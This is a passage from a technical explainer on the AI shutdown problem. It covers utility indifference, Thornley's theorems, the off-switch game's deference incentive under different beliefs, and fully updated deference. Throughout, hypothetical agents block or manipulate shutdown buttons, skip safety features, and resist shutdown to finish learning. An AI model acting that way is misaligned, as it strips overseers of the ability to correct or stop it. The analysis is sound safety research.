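5. otherwise maximises U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 2, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent then expects 6. If it can block the button by giving up 1 unit of utility, it gets 9, so it blocks the button. If shutdown is worth 20 instead, the agent does best by making sure the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that cannot reach its own button might then deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it.

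Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, removes both incentives by adding a correction to the utility of shutdown. The correction equals what the agent would expect from U_N if the button is not pressed minus what it would expect from U_S if it is. In the example the correction is 10 − 2 = 8, which raises the value of shutdown from 2 to 10. The agent then expects 10 whether or not someone presses the button, so it has no incentive to change the odds of a press. It still shuts down after a press because the correction is by then a fixed amount, and adding a constant to a utility function does not change what an agent does, as Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains.

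But the correction also compensates the agent for damage to its own shutdown mechanism. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery and could include a feature that stops the machinery when someone presses the button. Suppose that omitting this feature saves a little effort, which raises the value of normal operation from 10 to 11, but makes a shutdown disastrous, which lowers its value from 2 to −100. The correction rises from 8 to 111, so the agent now expects 11 whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore omits the feature, and would do so however large the disaster and however small the saving.

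The agent also judges each plan by how well things go if nobody presses the button, which leads it to manipulate the button. Suppose U_N gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. A plan to just watch the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, then an unpressed button always means heads, and the plan counts as worth 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect how the coin lands. Arbital describes a similar failure in a related proposal, where the agent commits to pressing the button if an asteroid hits the Earth and then acts as if this had made the impact less likely.

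Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that this approach can at best make a robot indifferent. In their preprint, they call the shutdown problem "essentially analogous" to the game in which the human presses the switch at random. In the IJCAI version, they keep the comparison with the indifference results but leave out the stronger claim. The analogy is loose, because the agent's actions in the earlier model can change the probability of a press, and a press can depend on other events, such as the coin. It does hold in the respect that matters here. U_N and U_S are fixed from the start, so the agent learns nothing new from a press about what is worth doing.

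Robbie needs no compensation because it wants the booking to go ahead only if Harriet would benefit. It also has a reason to keep the switch working. Robbie would book and expect 10 if the switch were broken, but would defer and expect 18 if it worked. It would therefore give up as much as 8 to repair the switch, while the indifferent agent would give up nothing.

Soares and colleagues had already considered uncertainty about the utility function and doubted that it would be enough. They imagine an agent whose programmers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction, leaving it to find out what satisfies them. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. Although it is unsure which drugs to use, it has no doubt that drugging people is good, so it is in the same position as the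 certain Robbie when someone tries to switch it off.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes a related objection to robots that learn what people value. Such a robot has an incentive to follow a shutdown instruction if the instruction carries information about which actions are valuable. Carey constructs scenarios in which the robot loses this incentive because programmers made errors in the set of reward functions it considers. Carey would prefer a guarantee that depended on less, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. This objection limits the comparison with utility indifference. Robbie has a stronger reason to keep the switch than an indifferent robot does, but only while Robbie believes the human might be right to press it.

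### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about a wider class of agents than those that maximise expected utility. He wants agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. (*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, since it may be desirable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.)

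In the First Theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it thinks at least one step ahead and that it does not mind manipulating the button for its own sake. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press.

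An agent could avoid this result by having no preference either way, but the Second Theorem makes that unlikely for a useful agent. Thornley considers an agent that discovers facts and may have a short or a long life before shutdown. It can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long life. For a given length of life, it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose its preferences are transitive and also complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Then it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the pairs, and it has some preference about when it shuts down in the other 30 or more.

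The Third Theorem concerns patience. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first, and is indifferent between shutting down at the start of the second period and discovering nothing in that period before shutting down. It would then give up the 50 facts to avoid an early shutdown and discover the 101. More patient agents are more useful, but they will also give up more to manipulate the button.

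Robbie prefers booking to being off by 10 on average, but the First Theorem does not imply that it will disable the switch, because Robbie falls outside Thornley's setting. In that setting, the agent's choice may change only the probability of a press, and not what the agent expects to happen given a press or given no press. A robot that learns from the button breaks this restriction. If Robbie asks and Harriet does not press, she is certain to find the hotel worth the price, and the booking is worth 30 on average. If Robbie disables the switch, there is also no press, but the chance that she will find the hotel worth the price is only 60 per cent, and the booking is worth 10 on average.

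The theorem would still not apply if we left Harriet's opinion of the hotel out of the description of what happens, so that the two bookings looked the same. Robbie would still value one at 30 and the other at 10, which would violate a different condition of the theorem, that the agent be indifferent between courses of events that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button.

The other two theorems are about preferences between outcomes, and Robbie can satisfy their conditions. It would rather book a hotel it knows to be worth 50 than shut down, and it would give up something to do so. Thornley takes such preferences to suggest that an agent will spend resources to prevent shutdown. That inference holds only if someone might press the switch when the agent would want to continue if it knew the facts. A rational Harriet presses the switch only when the booking would be bad for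 her, and in those cases Robbie would want to stop too.

The First Theorem applies to Robbie in the lightning case, where a booking that goes ahead is worth 10 on average whether or not Robbie protected itself. It also applies if Robbie is certain that U is 10 and Harriet sometimes errs. In both cases, Robbie will prevent a press, as the theorem predicts. If Robbie is certain and Harriet is rational, there is no chance of a press for Robbie to reduce, so the theorem does not apply, and deferring is worth the same as booking.

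Thornley accepts that an agent that always did what people wanted would shut down when they wanted it to. He looks for another solution because such agents have so far proved difficult to create. The off-switch game starts with a robot whose only goal is the human's utility, so it assumes that designers have already solved a large part of that problem.

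## A bell-shaped belief: how the incentive grows with uncertainty

With a rational human, a robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring, but Robbie, who thinks the hotel could be worth anything from −40 to 60, gains 8. To see how the incentive changes with the robot's uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief is a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose centre and width can be changed separately. The bell shape is also a reasonable guess when U adds up many small, independent influences, such as a hotel's location, beds and breakfast.

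### The normal curve

Two numbers define a normal belief. The mean, μ (mu), is the robot's average estimate of U. The standard deviation, σ (sigma), measures the width of the curve, and so how uncertain the robot is. The robot gives a probability of about 68 per cent to values of U within one σ of the mean, and about 95 per cent to values within two. The square of σ is the variance.

Every normal belief is a shifted and stretched copy of the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If Z follows the standard distribution, then U = μ + σZ. The formula for the incentive uses two functions that describe Z:

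- φ(z), the density, is the height of the standard curve at z. It equals e^(−z²/2) / √(2π), which is 0.399 at z = 0, 0.242 at 1 and 0.054 at 2. The curve is symmetric, so φ(−z) = φ(z).
- Φ(z), the cumulative probability, is the chance that Z is below z. It is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.159 at −1 and 0.023 at −2.

### Deriving the formula

With a rational human, Δ is the smaller of the expected gain G and the expected loss L. The mean μ is G − L, so when μ is positive, L is smaller and we only have to calculate L.

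U is negative when Z is below −μ/σ, which has probability Φ(−μ/σ). In those cases the loss is −U = −μ − σZ, and in all other cases it is 0. We can average the two parts of the loss separately. The constant part, −μ, contributes −μΦ(−μ/σ). The other part contributes −σ times the integral of zφ(z) from minus infinity up to −μ/σ. The slope of φ at any point z is −zφ(z), so that integral is −φ(μ/σ), and the contribution is σφ(μ/σ). Adding the parts gives

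L = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ).

If μ is negative, G is the smaller of the two, and the same calculation on the other side of 0 gives the same expression with −μ in place of μ. Writing |μ| for the size of the mean without its sign covers both cases:

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ).

Suppose Robbie's belief about a hotel is normal with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20. Then μ/σ is 0.5, φ(0.5) is 0.352 and Φ(−0.5) is 0.309. The incentive is 20 × 0.352 − 10 × 0.309, or about 3.96. Booking at once is worth 10 to Robbie and asking Harriet is worth 13.96.

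### How the mean and the width affect the incentive

The next table keeps the mean at 1 and varies only σ. It also splits Δ into the chance that the human presses the switch and the average harm that a press prevents, because L is the product of the two.

| σ | Chance of a press | Average harm a press averts | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.0042 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.53 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 1.28 | 0.396 |
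| 4 | 40.1% | 2.85 | 1.145 |

A wider belief makes bad outcomes both more likely and worse, so Δ rises with σ. The proportional increase is larger when σ is small. Doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 multiplies Δ by about 20, while doubling it from 2 to 4 multiplies Δ by about 3.

The slope of Δ with respect to σ is exactly φ(μ/σ). When σ grows slightly, the existing bad cases get worse, and some cases cross from good to bad. The cases that cross have a U of almost 0, so only the worsening of the existing bad cases affects the slope. The slope is always positive, so more uncertainty always strengthens the incentive when the belief is normal, though this can fail for beliefs of other shapes. The slope is at most 0.399, the peak height of the standard normal curve.

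Moving the mean μ away from 0 weakens the incentive Δ. If μ is positive and rises by a small amount, every bad case becomes less bad by that amount, so Δ falls by that amount times the chance that the human presses the switch. At μ = 1 and σ = 2, for instance, raising μ by 0.1 lowers Δ by about 0.03. For a given σ, Δ is largest at μ = 0, because the robot then has no idea whether acting or switching itself off is better. The two are equally good in expectation, G equals L, and Δ is 0.399σ.

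Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this behaviour in two plots. (The formula they prove for normal beliefs, Theorem 2, is part of their analysis of a human who makes mistakes.) One plot shows Δ against σ, with a curve for each of several fixed means. Every curve starts at 0 when σ = 0 and never goes below 0. By the formula, the curve for a mean of 0 is a straight line, and any other curve starts almost flat, then bends upward until it is nearly parallel to that line.

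The other plot is a contour map of Δ over the mean and σ, with darker colours for a stronger incentive. Its left and right halves mirror each other. A robot with a mean of 1 compares deferring with acting, and a robot with a mean of −1 compares deferring with switching off, but the human's answer is worth the same to both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the incentive to preserve the switch decreases as the expected utility of the action increases. That is true only for positive means. With σ at 1, raising the mean from −2 to −1 increases Δ from 0.0085 to 0.083, because it brings the robot closer to being undecided.

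### One function for every normal belief

Taking σ out of the formula as a common factor leaves a function of a single number, the ratio z = |μ|/σ:

Δ = σ × [φ(z) − zΦ(−z)].

The ratio measures how many standard deviations separate the robot's average estimate from 0, the point at which its best move would change. If we multiply both μ and σ by 10, z stays the same and Δ becomes 10 times larger, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. The table for μ = 1 therefore covers every other mean except 0. For example, Robbie's hotel, with a mean of 10 and a σ of 20, is the third row multiplied by 10.

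Statisticians call the function in square brackets the unit normal loss function. It gives the value of perfect information to someone choosing between two options with a normally distributed belief about the difference in their values. It appears here because deferring to a rational human is worth as much to the robot as learning U exactly.

### How fast the incentive vanishes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that their argument for deferring still works when the robot is highly confident that the action is good. They are right that Δ, the incentive to defer, stays positive, but it shrinks as the robot becomes more confident.

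| Ratio of mean to σ | Chance that the robot's best guess is wrong | Δ as a multiple of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.0085 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.00038 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.000007 |

For large ratios, Δ is close to σφ(z)/z², and φ(z) contains the factor e^(−z²/2), which shrinks faster than any ordinary exponential. Suppose we measure U in euros, and Robbie thinks a booking is worth 100 to Harriet, with a standard deviation of 25. The ratio is then 4, and asking her is worth less than a fiftieth of a cent.

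The incentive is weak partly because the belief is bell-shaped. Under this belief a bad booking is very unlikely, and even if the booking is bad, Robbie expects it to cost her only about 6 euros. A belief with the same mean and standard deviation but a small chance of a very large loss could give a far stronger incentive.

### What happens as the robot learns

A robot that watches people usually becomes more certain of what they want. Suppose Robbie starts with a σ of 2 and then hears several remarks from Harriet about similar hotels. Each remark equals the true U plus normal noise with mean 0 and variance 4. Robbie hears all of them before it moves, so its belief changes but the off-switch game stays the same.

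Bayes' rule here adds the precision of each independent observation to the precision of the belief, where precision is 1 divided by variance. Robbie starts with a precision of ¼, and each remark adds another ¼. After n remarks the precision is (n + 1)/4, so σ is 2/√(n + 1). σ falls to 1 after three remarks and to 0.5 after fifteen.

If the mean stays at 1, the incentive in the table for that mean falls from 0.396 before any remarks to 0.083 after three and 0.0042 after fifteen. Fifteen remarks reduce Robbie's uncertainty to a quarter of its starting value and the incentive to about a hundredth. After 63 remarks σ is 0.25 and the incentive is about 0.000002.

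Holding the mean at 1 somewhat exaggerates the decline. The remarks also move the mean, and sometimes they leave it near 0, where a robot with a σ of 0.5 still has an incentive of 0.2. If we use Robbie's initial belief to average over everything it might hear, the incentive is 0.093 after three remarks and 0.022 after fifteen. The value after fifteen is five times the figure for a fixed mean but still a small fraction of 0.396.

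Robbie's improved judgment accounts for the missing part. If Robbie could only book or switch itself off, hearing three remarks first would raise its expected utility by 0.303. Harriet's answer would then add 0.093, for the original total of 0.396. The total value of what Robbie can learn about U is fixed, so the more of that value it gets from her remarks, the less it can gain from letting her decide whether to switch it off.

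### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, objects that such a robot will eventually stop needing people, a problem he calls fully updated deference. A robot unsure of its goal may defer for now, but it can also study people until it has learned all it can about what they want. After that, it has no more reason to defer than a robot with a fixed goal. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown now so it can finish learning and act on the result.

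Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, so the AI rules out blue paperclips. If it then guesses between the other two, it has an even chance of being right, so it can expect half of the best possible result. Making a mixture of the two also gets half.

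If the AI lets the programmer turn it off, people will go on to pursue what they really want. Suppose they would achieve 70 per cent of the best possible result by the AI's standard. Shutdown is then better than guessing, which is the argument for expecting such an AI to accept it. But the AI could get 100 per cent by resisting shutdown, finding out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and then making the ones they want.

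Theorem 1 lets us answer part of this objection exactly. With a rational human, Δ is never negative, so learning can make the robot indifferent between deferring and disabling the switch, but it cannot make the robot prefer disabling it. If the robot's belief is normal, it doesn't reach indifference either, because σ stays above 0 after any finite number of observations. Russell gives the same reply in the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He writes that the AI will announce any proposed action and wait, and that waiting makes no difference to it only if it has no doubt about the human's answer.

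Russell treats continued observation as one more action the AI can propose. He sees no problem with the AI carrying on if this is absolutely guaranteed to be harmless. If it might do harm, for example by using scarce resources or blocking train tracks, the AI cannot be sure people would allow it, so it has a reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are more cautious, acknowledging that a robot with sources of information besides the human's decision at the switch might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide.

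The reply also depends on the human being rational by the robot's own measure of U. The AI in the example assumes that people want paperclips or staples. Suppose it settles on red paperclips, and the programmer reaches for the switch because she wants no paperclips. By the AI's measure she is mistaken, so Theorem 1 does not apply. The AI is then like a robot that is certain of U and faces a human who errs, and it does better by stopping her.

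Russell answers that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had initially given every other goal zero probability. He adds that if the AI's final goal differed only slightly from the true one, so that people got 99.9 per cent of the possible utility, they would probably still do far better than they would unaided. Yudkowsky replies that every learning rule anyone can now state would end up far from human values. He also argues that the AI does not need to become certain before it acts, because it will stop looking for evidence once it expects no further evidence to settle its remaining doubts. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want.

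The off-switch game cannot settle that question, because it assumes that the robot's payoff is the human's true utility. It does show how much a small incentive can protect the human while the game's assumptions hold. Suppose Harriet is too polite about hotels, and her remarks average 1 when the true value is −3. After fifteen remarks, Robbie has a mean of 1 and a σ of 0.5, and considers −3 almost impossible. It still asks, because it expects asking to be better by 0.0042, and Harriet refuses. But if Robbie believed that she gave the wrong answer even 0.5 per cent of the time, it would book without asking, and she would lose 3.

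### Learning the belief from comparisons

So far μ and σ have been assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows how a robot could obtain them from data. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it, who then chooses an action. Here the human's message is a list of choices she has made between pairs of options, which the robot uses to estimate her utility function. The robot then considers a new option and can carry it out, leave the status quo in place, or defer to her.

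The example is a risotto recipe in which only the amount of butter varies, on a scale from 1 to 9. The robot cannot see the curve that gives the human's utility for each amount. It learns only from eight comparisons, such as her preference for 6.5 over 3.5 and for 1 over 9.

The robot represents its belief as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. It gives a normal belief about the utility of any one amount of butter and specifies how closely the utilities of any two amounts are related. Before seeing any comparisons, the robot considers a wide range of curves possible. Each comparison then rules out the curves that disagree with it if the human never errs, or makes them less likely if she sometimes does.

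Benavoli and colleagues plot the robot's belief after the eight comparisons and again after 30. After 30, the robot's average curve ranks the recipes in the same order as the human's hidden curve, but the two curves still have different shapes. More comparisons would not fully remove the difference, because they show which recipe she prefers but not by how much. The difference has a limited effect on deferring, because the robot has a reason to ask only if it doubts which recipe she prefers.

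*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same three researchers, applies the method to an online retailer that must decide whether to refund a customer for a defective product. It reuses the sets of 8 and 30 comparisons, but the numbers from 1 to 9 now stand for different ways of handling the claim.

In both papers, the formula for the value of deferring is long because the new option and the status quo each have an uncertain utility. If the human is rational, it reduces to the formula for Δ derived above, with U now the utility of the new option minus that of the status quo. The mean of U is the difference between the two utilities' means, and its variance is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance.

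The covariance can greatly change how much asking is worth. Suppose the new risotto has a mean advantage of 1, and the robot's belief about each recipe has a variance of 4. If the beliefs are unrelated, the variance of the difference is 8, σ is 2.83, and asking is worth 0.70. If the recipes are so alike that the covariance is 3.5, the variance of the difference is 1, and asking is worth 0.083. A robot can be very unsure how much someone likes risotto and still have little reason to ask which of two similar risottos she prefers.

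Benavoli and colleagues prove that the original game's results still hold when the robot learns its belief in this way. Deferring to a rational human is always optimal for an uncertain robot, and a robot that is certain never does best by deferring to a human who makes random errors. They also show that the human has no incentive to send false comparisons, because the robot is trying to maximise her utility and misleading it would only hurt her. She does have an incentive if she knows in advance that she will make a particular mistake at the switch, since a false message could then lead the robot to the right choice without asking her.

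The researchers tested the results in 1,000 simulations. In each one, they drew a random utility curve, generated 30 comparisons with some errors, and had the robot decide what to do under each of four ways of computing its belief. One method kept only the most probable curve and discarded all uncertainty, which they treat as equivalent to estimating the utility with an ordinary neural network. A robot using that method never deferred. The other three methods kept track of uncertainty, two of them approximately, and led to relatively similar decisions.

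The single-curve robot behaves like any robot that is certain of U and faces a human who errs. The other three methods give similar results, which is more informative because it suggests that a rough estimate of uncertainty is enough for most of these decisions. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give only point predictions, and that being approximately right about uncertainty is better than ignoring it.

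Their second paper also considers which option the robot should propose. One strategy is to score each option by the average of its utility or the status quo's, whichever is larger, and propose the option with the highest score. Researchers who use machine learning to search for good designs call this strategy expected improvement. When a rational human has the last word, the strategy can favour a riskier option. Suppose the status quo is worth 0, one option has a mean of 1 and a σ of 0.5, and another has a mean of 0.5 and a σ of 2. A robot that had to act alone would choose the first option because its mean is higher. If the robot can defer, proposing the first option is worth 1.004 and proposing the second is worth 1.073, because the human will stop an option that is worse than the status quo.

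Benavoli and colleagues contrast this with proposing whatever the human is most likely to accept. In the same example, that strategy picks the safer option, which she would approve 98 per cent of the time, over the uncertain one, which she would approve 60 per cent of the time. They call it "corporate" because it would lead to many messages over repeated interactions, and companies that charge by use earn more when people use their systems often.

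The normal curve is an approximation. The exact belief implied by the comparisons is lopsided, and one of the four methods in the simulations computes it by sampling instead of using a normal curve. The approximation can change whether the robot has an incentive at all. If the human never errs and has already compared the new recipe directly with the old one, the exact belief leaves no doubt about which she prefers, so Δ is 0. A normal curve extends without limit in both directions, so it always leaves some probability that she prefers the other recipe, and Δ stays above 0.

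## Beliefs of other shapes: when more variance does not mean more deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude from their plots that the more uncertain a robot is about its objective, the stronger its incentive to let the human decide. They later repeat this as the main lesson of their analysis, without limiting it to any kind of belief. But the plots all assume a normally distributed belief, and the claim can fail for beliefs of other shapes, even if the human is rational. When the human is rational, Δ equals min(G, L) for any belief, so calculating G and L is enough to test the claim.

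### Same variance, different incentive

Robbie's original belief about the hotel was uniform between −40 and 60. In Neth's variant it is uniform between −10 and 90. Both ranges are 100 wide, so both beliefs have a variance of 100²/12, or about 833.

In the variant, booking at once is worth the mean, 40. Harriet would approve in 90 per cent of cases, and in those cases the hotel is worth 45 to her on average, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The incentive to defer is 0.5, compared with 8 for the original hotel. Neth uses the example to show that Robbie has a reason to ask, though a weak one, even when it is 90 per cent sure that Harriet would approve.

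This comparison alone does not refute the claim, because the two means differ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the incentive weakens as the mean rises. A fairer test keeps the mean fixed. Suppose Robbie can either buy Harriet a cinema ticket, which is equally likely to be worth −1 or 3 to her, or enter her in a free raffle, which is worth 100 to her with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Both actions have a mean of 1, but the variance is 4 for the ticket and 99 for the raffle.

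The expected loss from the film is ½ × 1 = 0.5 and the expected gain is ½ × 3 = 1.5, so Δ is the smaller of the two, 0.5. The raffle cannot leave Harriet worse off, so its expected loss and Δ are both 0. Robbie is far more uncertain about the raffle, as measured by variance, but gains nothing by asking her about it.

The raffle is an extreme case because no outcome is bad, but adding a small possible loss changes little. Suppose the trouble of entering makes losing worth −0.1 to Harriet and winning worth 109.9. The mean is still 1 and the variance is about 120, but Δ is only 0.099. A symmetric belief can also combine high variance with a small Δ. Suppose an action is worth 1 with probability 0.98, and −19 or 21 with probability 0.01 each. This belief is symmetric around 1 and has twice the variance of the belief about the film, but its Δ is only 0.19.

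| Robbie's belief | Mean | Variance | Chance that acting is a mistake | Average cost of the mistake | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, −40 to 60 | 10 | 833 | 40% | 20 | 8 |
| Uniform, −10 to 90 | 40 | 833 | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Film: −1 or 3 | 1 | 4 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Free raffle: 0 or 100 | 1 | 99 | 0% | none | 0 |
| Usually 1, rarely −19 or 21 | 1 | 8 | 1% | 19 | 0.19 |

### What the incentive measures

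The incentive Δ is how much Robbie would expect to lose by following its own best guess instead of always making the right choice. It equals the chance that the guess is wrong times the average loss when it is wrong, as the last three columns of the table show.

Variance, by contrast, is the average squared distance of U from its mean, so it counts differences between good outcomes as well as between good and bad ones. Harriet cares a great deal whether the raffle pays 0 or 100, but the difference doesn't affect whether Robbie should enter her.

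A short formula makes the difference clear. G + L is the average size of U without its sign, E|U|, and G − L is the mean, μ. The smaller of two numbers is half of their sum minus the size of their difference, so

Δ = ½ (E|U| − |μ|).

For the film, |U| is 1 or 3 and averages 2, so Δ is ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5. For the raffle, E|U| equals the mean of U, so Δ is 0.

Variance does set an upper limit on the incentive. The average of U² is μ² + σ², and E|U| is never more than the square root of that average, so

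Δ ≤ ½ (√(μ² + σ²) − |μ|).

With a mean of 1 and a variance of 99, as in the raffle, the limit is ½ × (10 − 1) = 4.5. An action worth 10 with probability 0.55 and −10 with probability 0.45 has the same mean and variance and reaches this limit. A normal belief with that mean and variance gives Δ = 3.49. So Δ can be anywhere from 0 to 4.5 for the same mean and variance.

Other general measures of uncertainty have the same problem. In one passage, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a robot that knows what it should do has a low-entropy belief. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the possible values, not on the values themselves. Any two equally likely values have an entropy of one bit, but Δ is 0.5 if the values are −1 and 3, and 50 if they are −100 and 102. Four equally likely values of 20, 30, 40 and 50 have a higher entropy of two bits, but Δ is 0 because all four are positive.

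A robot can even gain a stronger reason to ask as it becomes less uncertain. Suppose Robbie starts with the uniform belief from −10 to 90, then learns that the hotel is next to a building site, from which it can infer only that U is below 10. Its belief is now uniform between −10 and 10. The variance has fallen from 833 to 33, but Δ has risen from 0.5 to 2.5, because Robbie now thinks booking is as likely to be worse than not booking as it is to be better.

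On average, however, evidence cannot raise Δ. Robbie's current G and L are each the average of their possible values after the evidence comes in. Δ is the smaller of the two, and the average of the smaller of two numbers is never more than the smaller of their averages, so the expected Δ after the evidence is at most the current Δ. In the example, Robbie had a 20 per cent chance of learning that U was below 10, which would make Δ 2.5. Otherwise it would have learned that U was at least 10, which leaves no reason to ask and makes Δ 0. The average is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.5, the same as before.

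### Adding spread without moving the mean

A version of the claim holds for beliefs of every shape, but only when comparing a belief with the same belief plus extra uncertainty. If the robot's belief about U changes to a belief about U + N, where N is a random amount that averages 0 for each value of U, then Δ is at least as large as before.

To prove this, start with a single value u and compare max(u, 0) with the average of max(u + N, 0):

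1. max(u + N, 0) is never less than u + N, which averages u. Its average is therefore at least u.
2. max(u + N, 0) is also never less than 0, so its average is at least 0.
3. Its average is therefore at least max(u, 0).

Averaging over u shows that the expected gain G is at least as large under the new belief. The mean, G − L, is unchanged, so L grows by the same amount as G, and so does Δ, the smaller of the two.

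The proof relies on max(u, 0) being convex. Its graph is flat up to 0 and then slopes upward, so any straight line between two points on the graph lies on or above it. Averaging a convex function over several values never gives less than the function's value at their average.

More variance strengthens the robot's incentive to defer only if it makes the robot less sure whether the action is good or bad. If Robbie learns that the good film is equally likely to be worth 1 or 5, instead of exactly 3, the variance rises from 4 to 6 but Δ stays at 0.5. If instead the bad film is equally likely to be worth −4 or 2, the variance rises to 8.5 and Δ doubles to 1, because a film that Robbie thought was bad might now be either good or worse than it thought.

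Economists call such a change a mean-preserving spread. Rothschild and Stiglitz, in *Increasing Risk* (1970), used it to define when one random quantity is riskier than another with the same mean. In their simplest case, some of the probability in a density moves outward on both sides without changing the mean. A spread always increases the variance, but a belief with a larger variance need not be a spread of one with a smaller variance. For example, the raffle is not a spread of the film, because a spread never improves the worst outcome, and the raffle's worst outcome is better than the film's, which is −1.

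The ranking of the film and the raffle also depends on what shutdown is worth. Suppose being off were worth 5 more to Harriet, perhaps because Robbie uses expensive electricity. The film would then be worth −6 or −2 relative to shutdown, so Robbie would switch itself off without asking. The raffle would be worth 95 with probability 0.01 and −5 otherwise, so Robbie's incentive to ask would be 0.95. Rothschild and Stiglitz's results imply that when two beliefs have the same mean, one gives at least as strong an incentive at every value of shutdown if and only if it is a spread of the other. If neither is a spread of the other, as with the film and the raffle, their ranking depends on the value of shutdown.

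The theorem explains the regular pattern in the plots. A normal belief with standard deviation 5 is the same as a normal belief with standard deviation 3 plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 4, because variances add and 9 + 16 = 25. Widening a normal belief around a fixed mean therefore always counts as added spread. Normal noise can be arbitrarily large in either direction, so it always makes some good cases bad and some bad cases good, and Δ always rises.

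Stretching a belief around its mean without changing its shape also raises Δ or leaves it level. If Robbie's belief about the hotel widens from a range of −40 to 60 to one of −90 to 110, the mean stays at 10 and Δ rises from 8 to 20.25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' claim is right for comparisons like these, but they are wrong to treat uncertainty as a single quantity that can rank any two beliefs.

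Δ is the value of learning U before choosing, and economists had found a similar limit on general claims about the value of information. In *The Determinants of Information Value*, Hilton (1981) concluded that some features of an information source affect its value in a consistent direction, but features of the decision and the decision-maker do not.

### Five statistics for any belief

Wängberg and colleagues also wanted an analysis that did not assume a normal belief, which they consider unrealistic. They let the human make mistakes, for example because her preferences are inconsistent or because she cannot process the available data in time, as in stock trading that takes milliseconds.

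Game theory assumes that players are rational, so Wängberg and colleagues need a way to represent a mistake as a rational choice. They use the Harsanyi transformation, which replaces a player's ignorance about the game with a random move by an imaginary player called Nature. Nature draws the value of U and then the human's type. A rational type maximises U, and an "anti-rational" type maximises −U. The robot sees neither draw, and the game then continues as before.

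Since the human has only two options, a wrong choice is always the worst one for her. A human who chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time therefore behaves like a player who is rational with probability 0.9 and anti-rational with probability 0.1. The robot shares its payoff with the rational type and plays a zero-sum game against the anti-rational type, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the game as cooperative, but Wängberg and colleagues call theirs non-cooperative because the robot and the human can disagree about what is good for her.

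Either type bases her decision only on whether U is positive or negative, so Wängberg and colleagues group all the values of U by sign, counting 0 as positive. They then describe the robot's belief with five numbers:

- p, the probability that U is at least 0;
- e⁺, the average of U when it is at least 0;
- e⁻, the average of U when it is negative;
- r⁺, the probability that the human chooses correctly when U is at least 0;
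- r⁻, the probability that she chooses correctly when U is negative.

Switching off is worth 0, and acting is worth the mean of U, which is p × e⁺ + (1 − p) × e⁻. If the robot defers, a good action goes ahead only if the human is right, and a bad action goes ahead only if she is wrong. Deferring is therefore worth

p × r⁺ × e⁺ + (1 − p) × (1 − r⁻) × e⁻.

For the original hotel, p is 0.6, e⁺ is 30 and e⁻ is −20. Suppose Harriet approves 90 per cent of the bookings that would be good for her and refuses 80 per cent of those that would be bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 30 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 16.2 − 1.6 = 14.6. Booking at once is worth 10, so Δ is 4.6 and Robbie should ask.

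### Two misprints

Theorem 9 in the paper is meant to give these values, but its last term has r⁻ where it should have 1 − r⁻. The printed formula therefore counts the losses from bad actions that the human correctly stops instead of the losses from those she wrongly allows. For Harriet it gives 16.2 − 6.4 = 9.8, which would make deferring slightly worse than booking. If she never made mistakes, the formula would give 10, the same as booking, when the true value of deferring is 18. The proof under the theorem uses the correct probability.

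Corollary 10, which is meant to say when acting is better than deferring, contains another slip. It requires −p × r⁺ × e⁺ + (1 − p) × r⁻ × e⁻ to be positive. Since e⁻ is negative, neither term can be positive, so according to the printed condition a robot would never do better by acting, however unreliable the human. The statement leaves out a term, p × e⁺, which appears partway through the proof. With that term restored, acting is better than deferring if and only if

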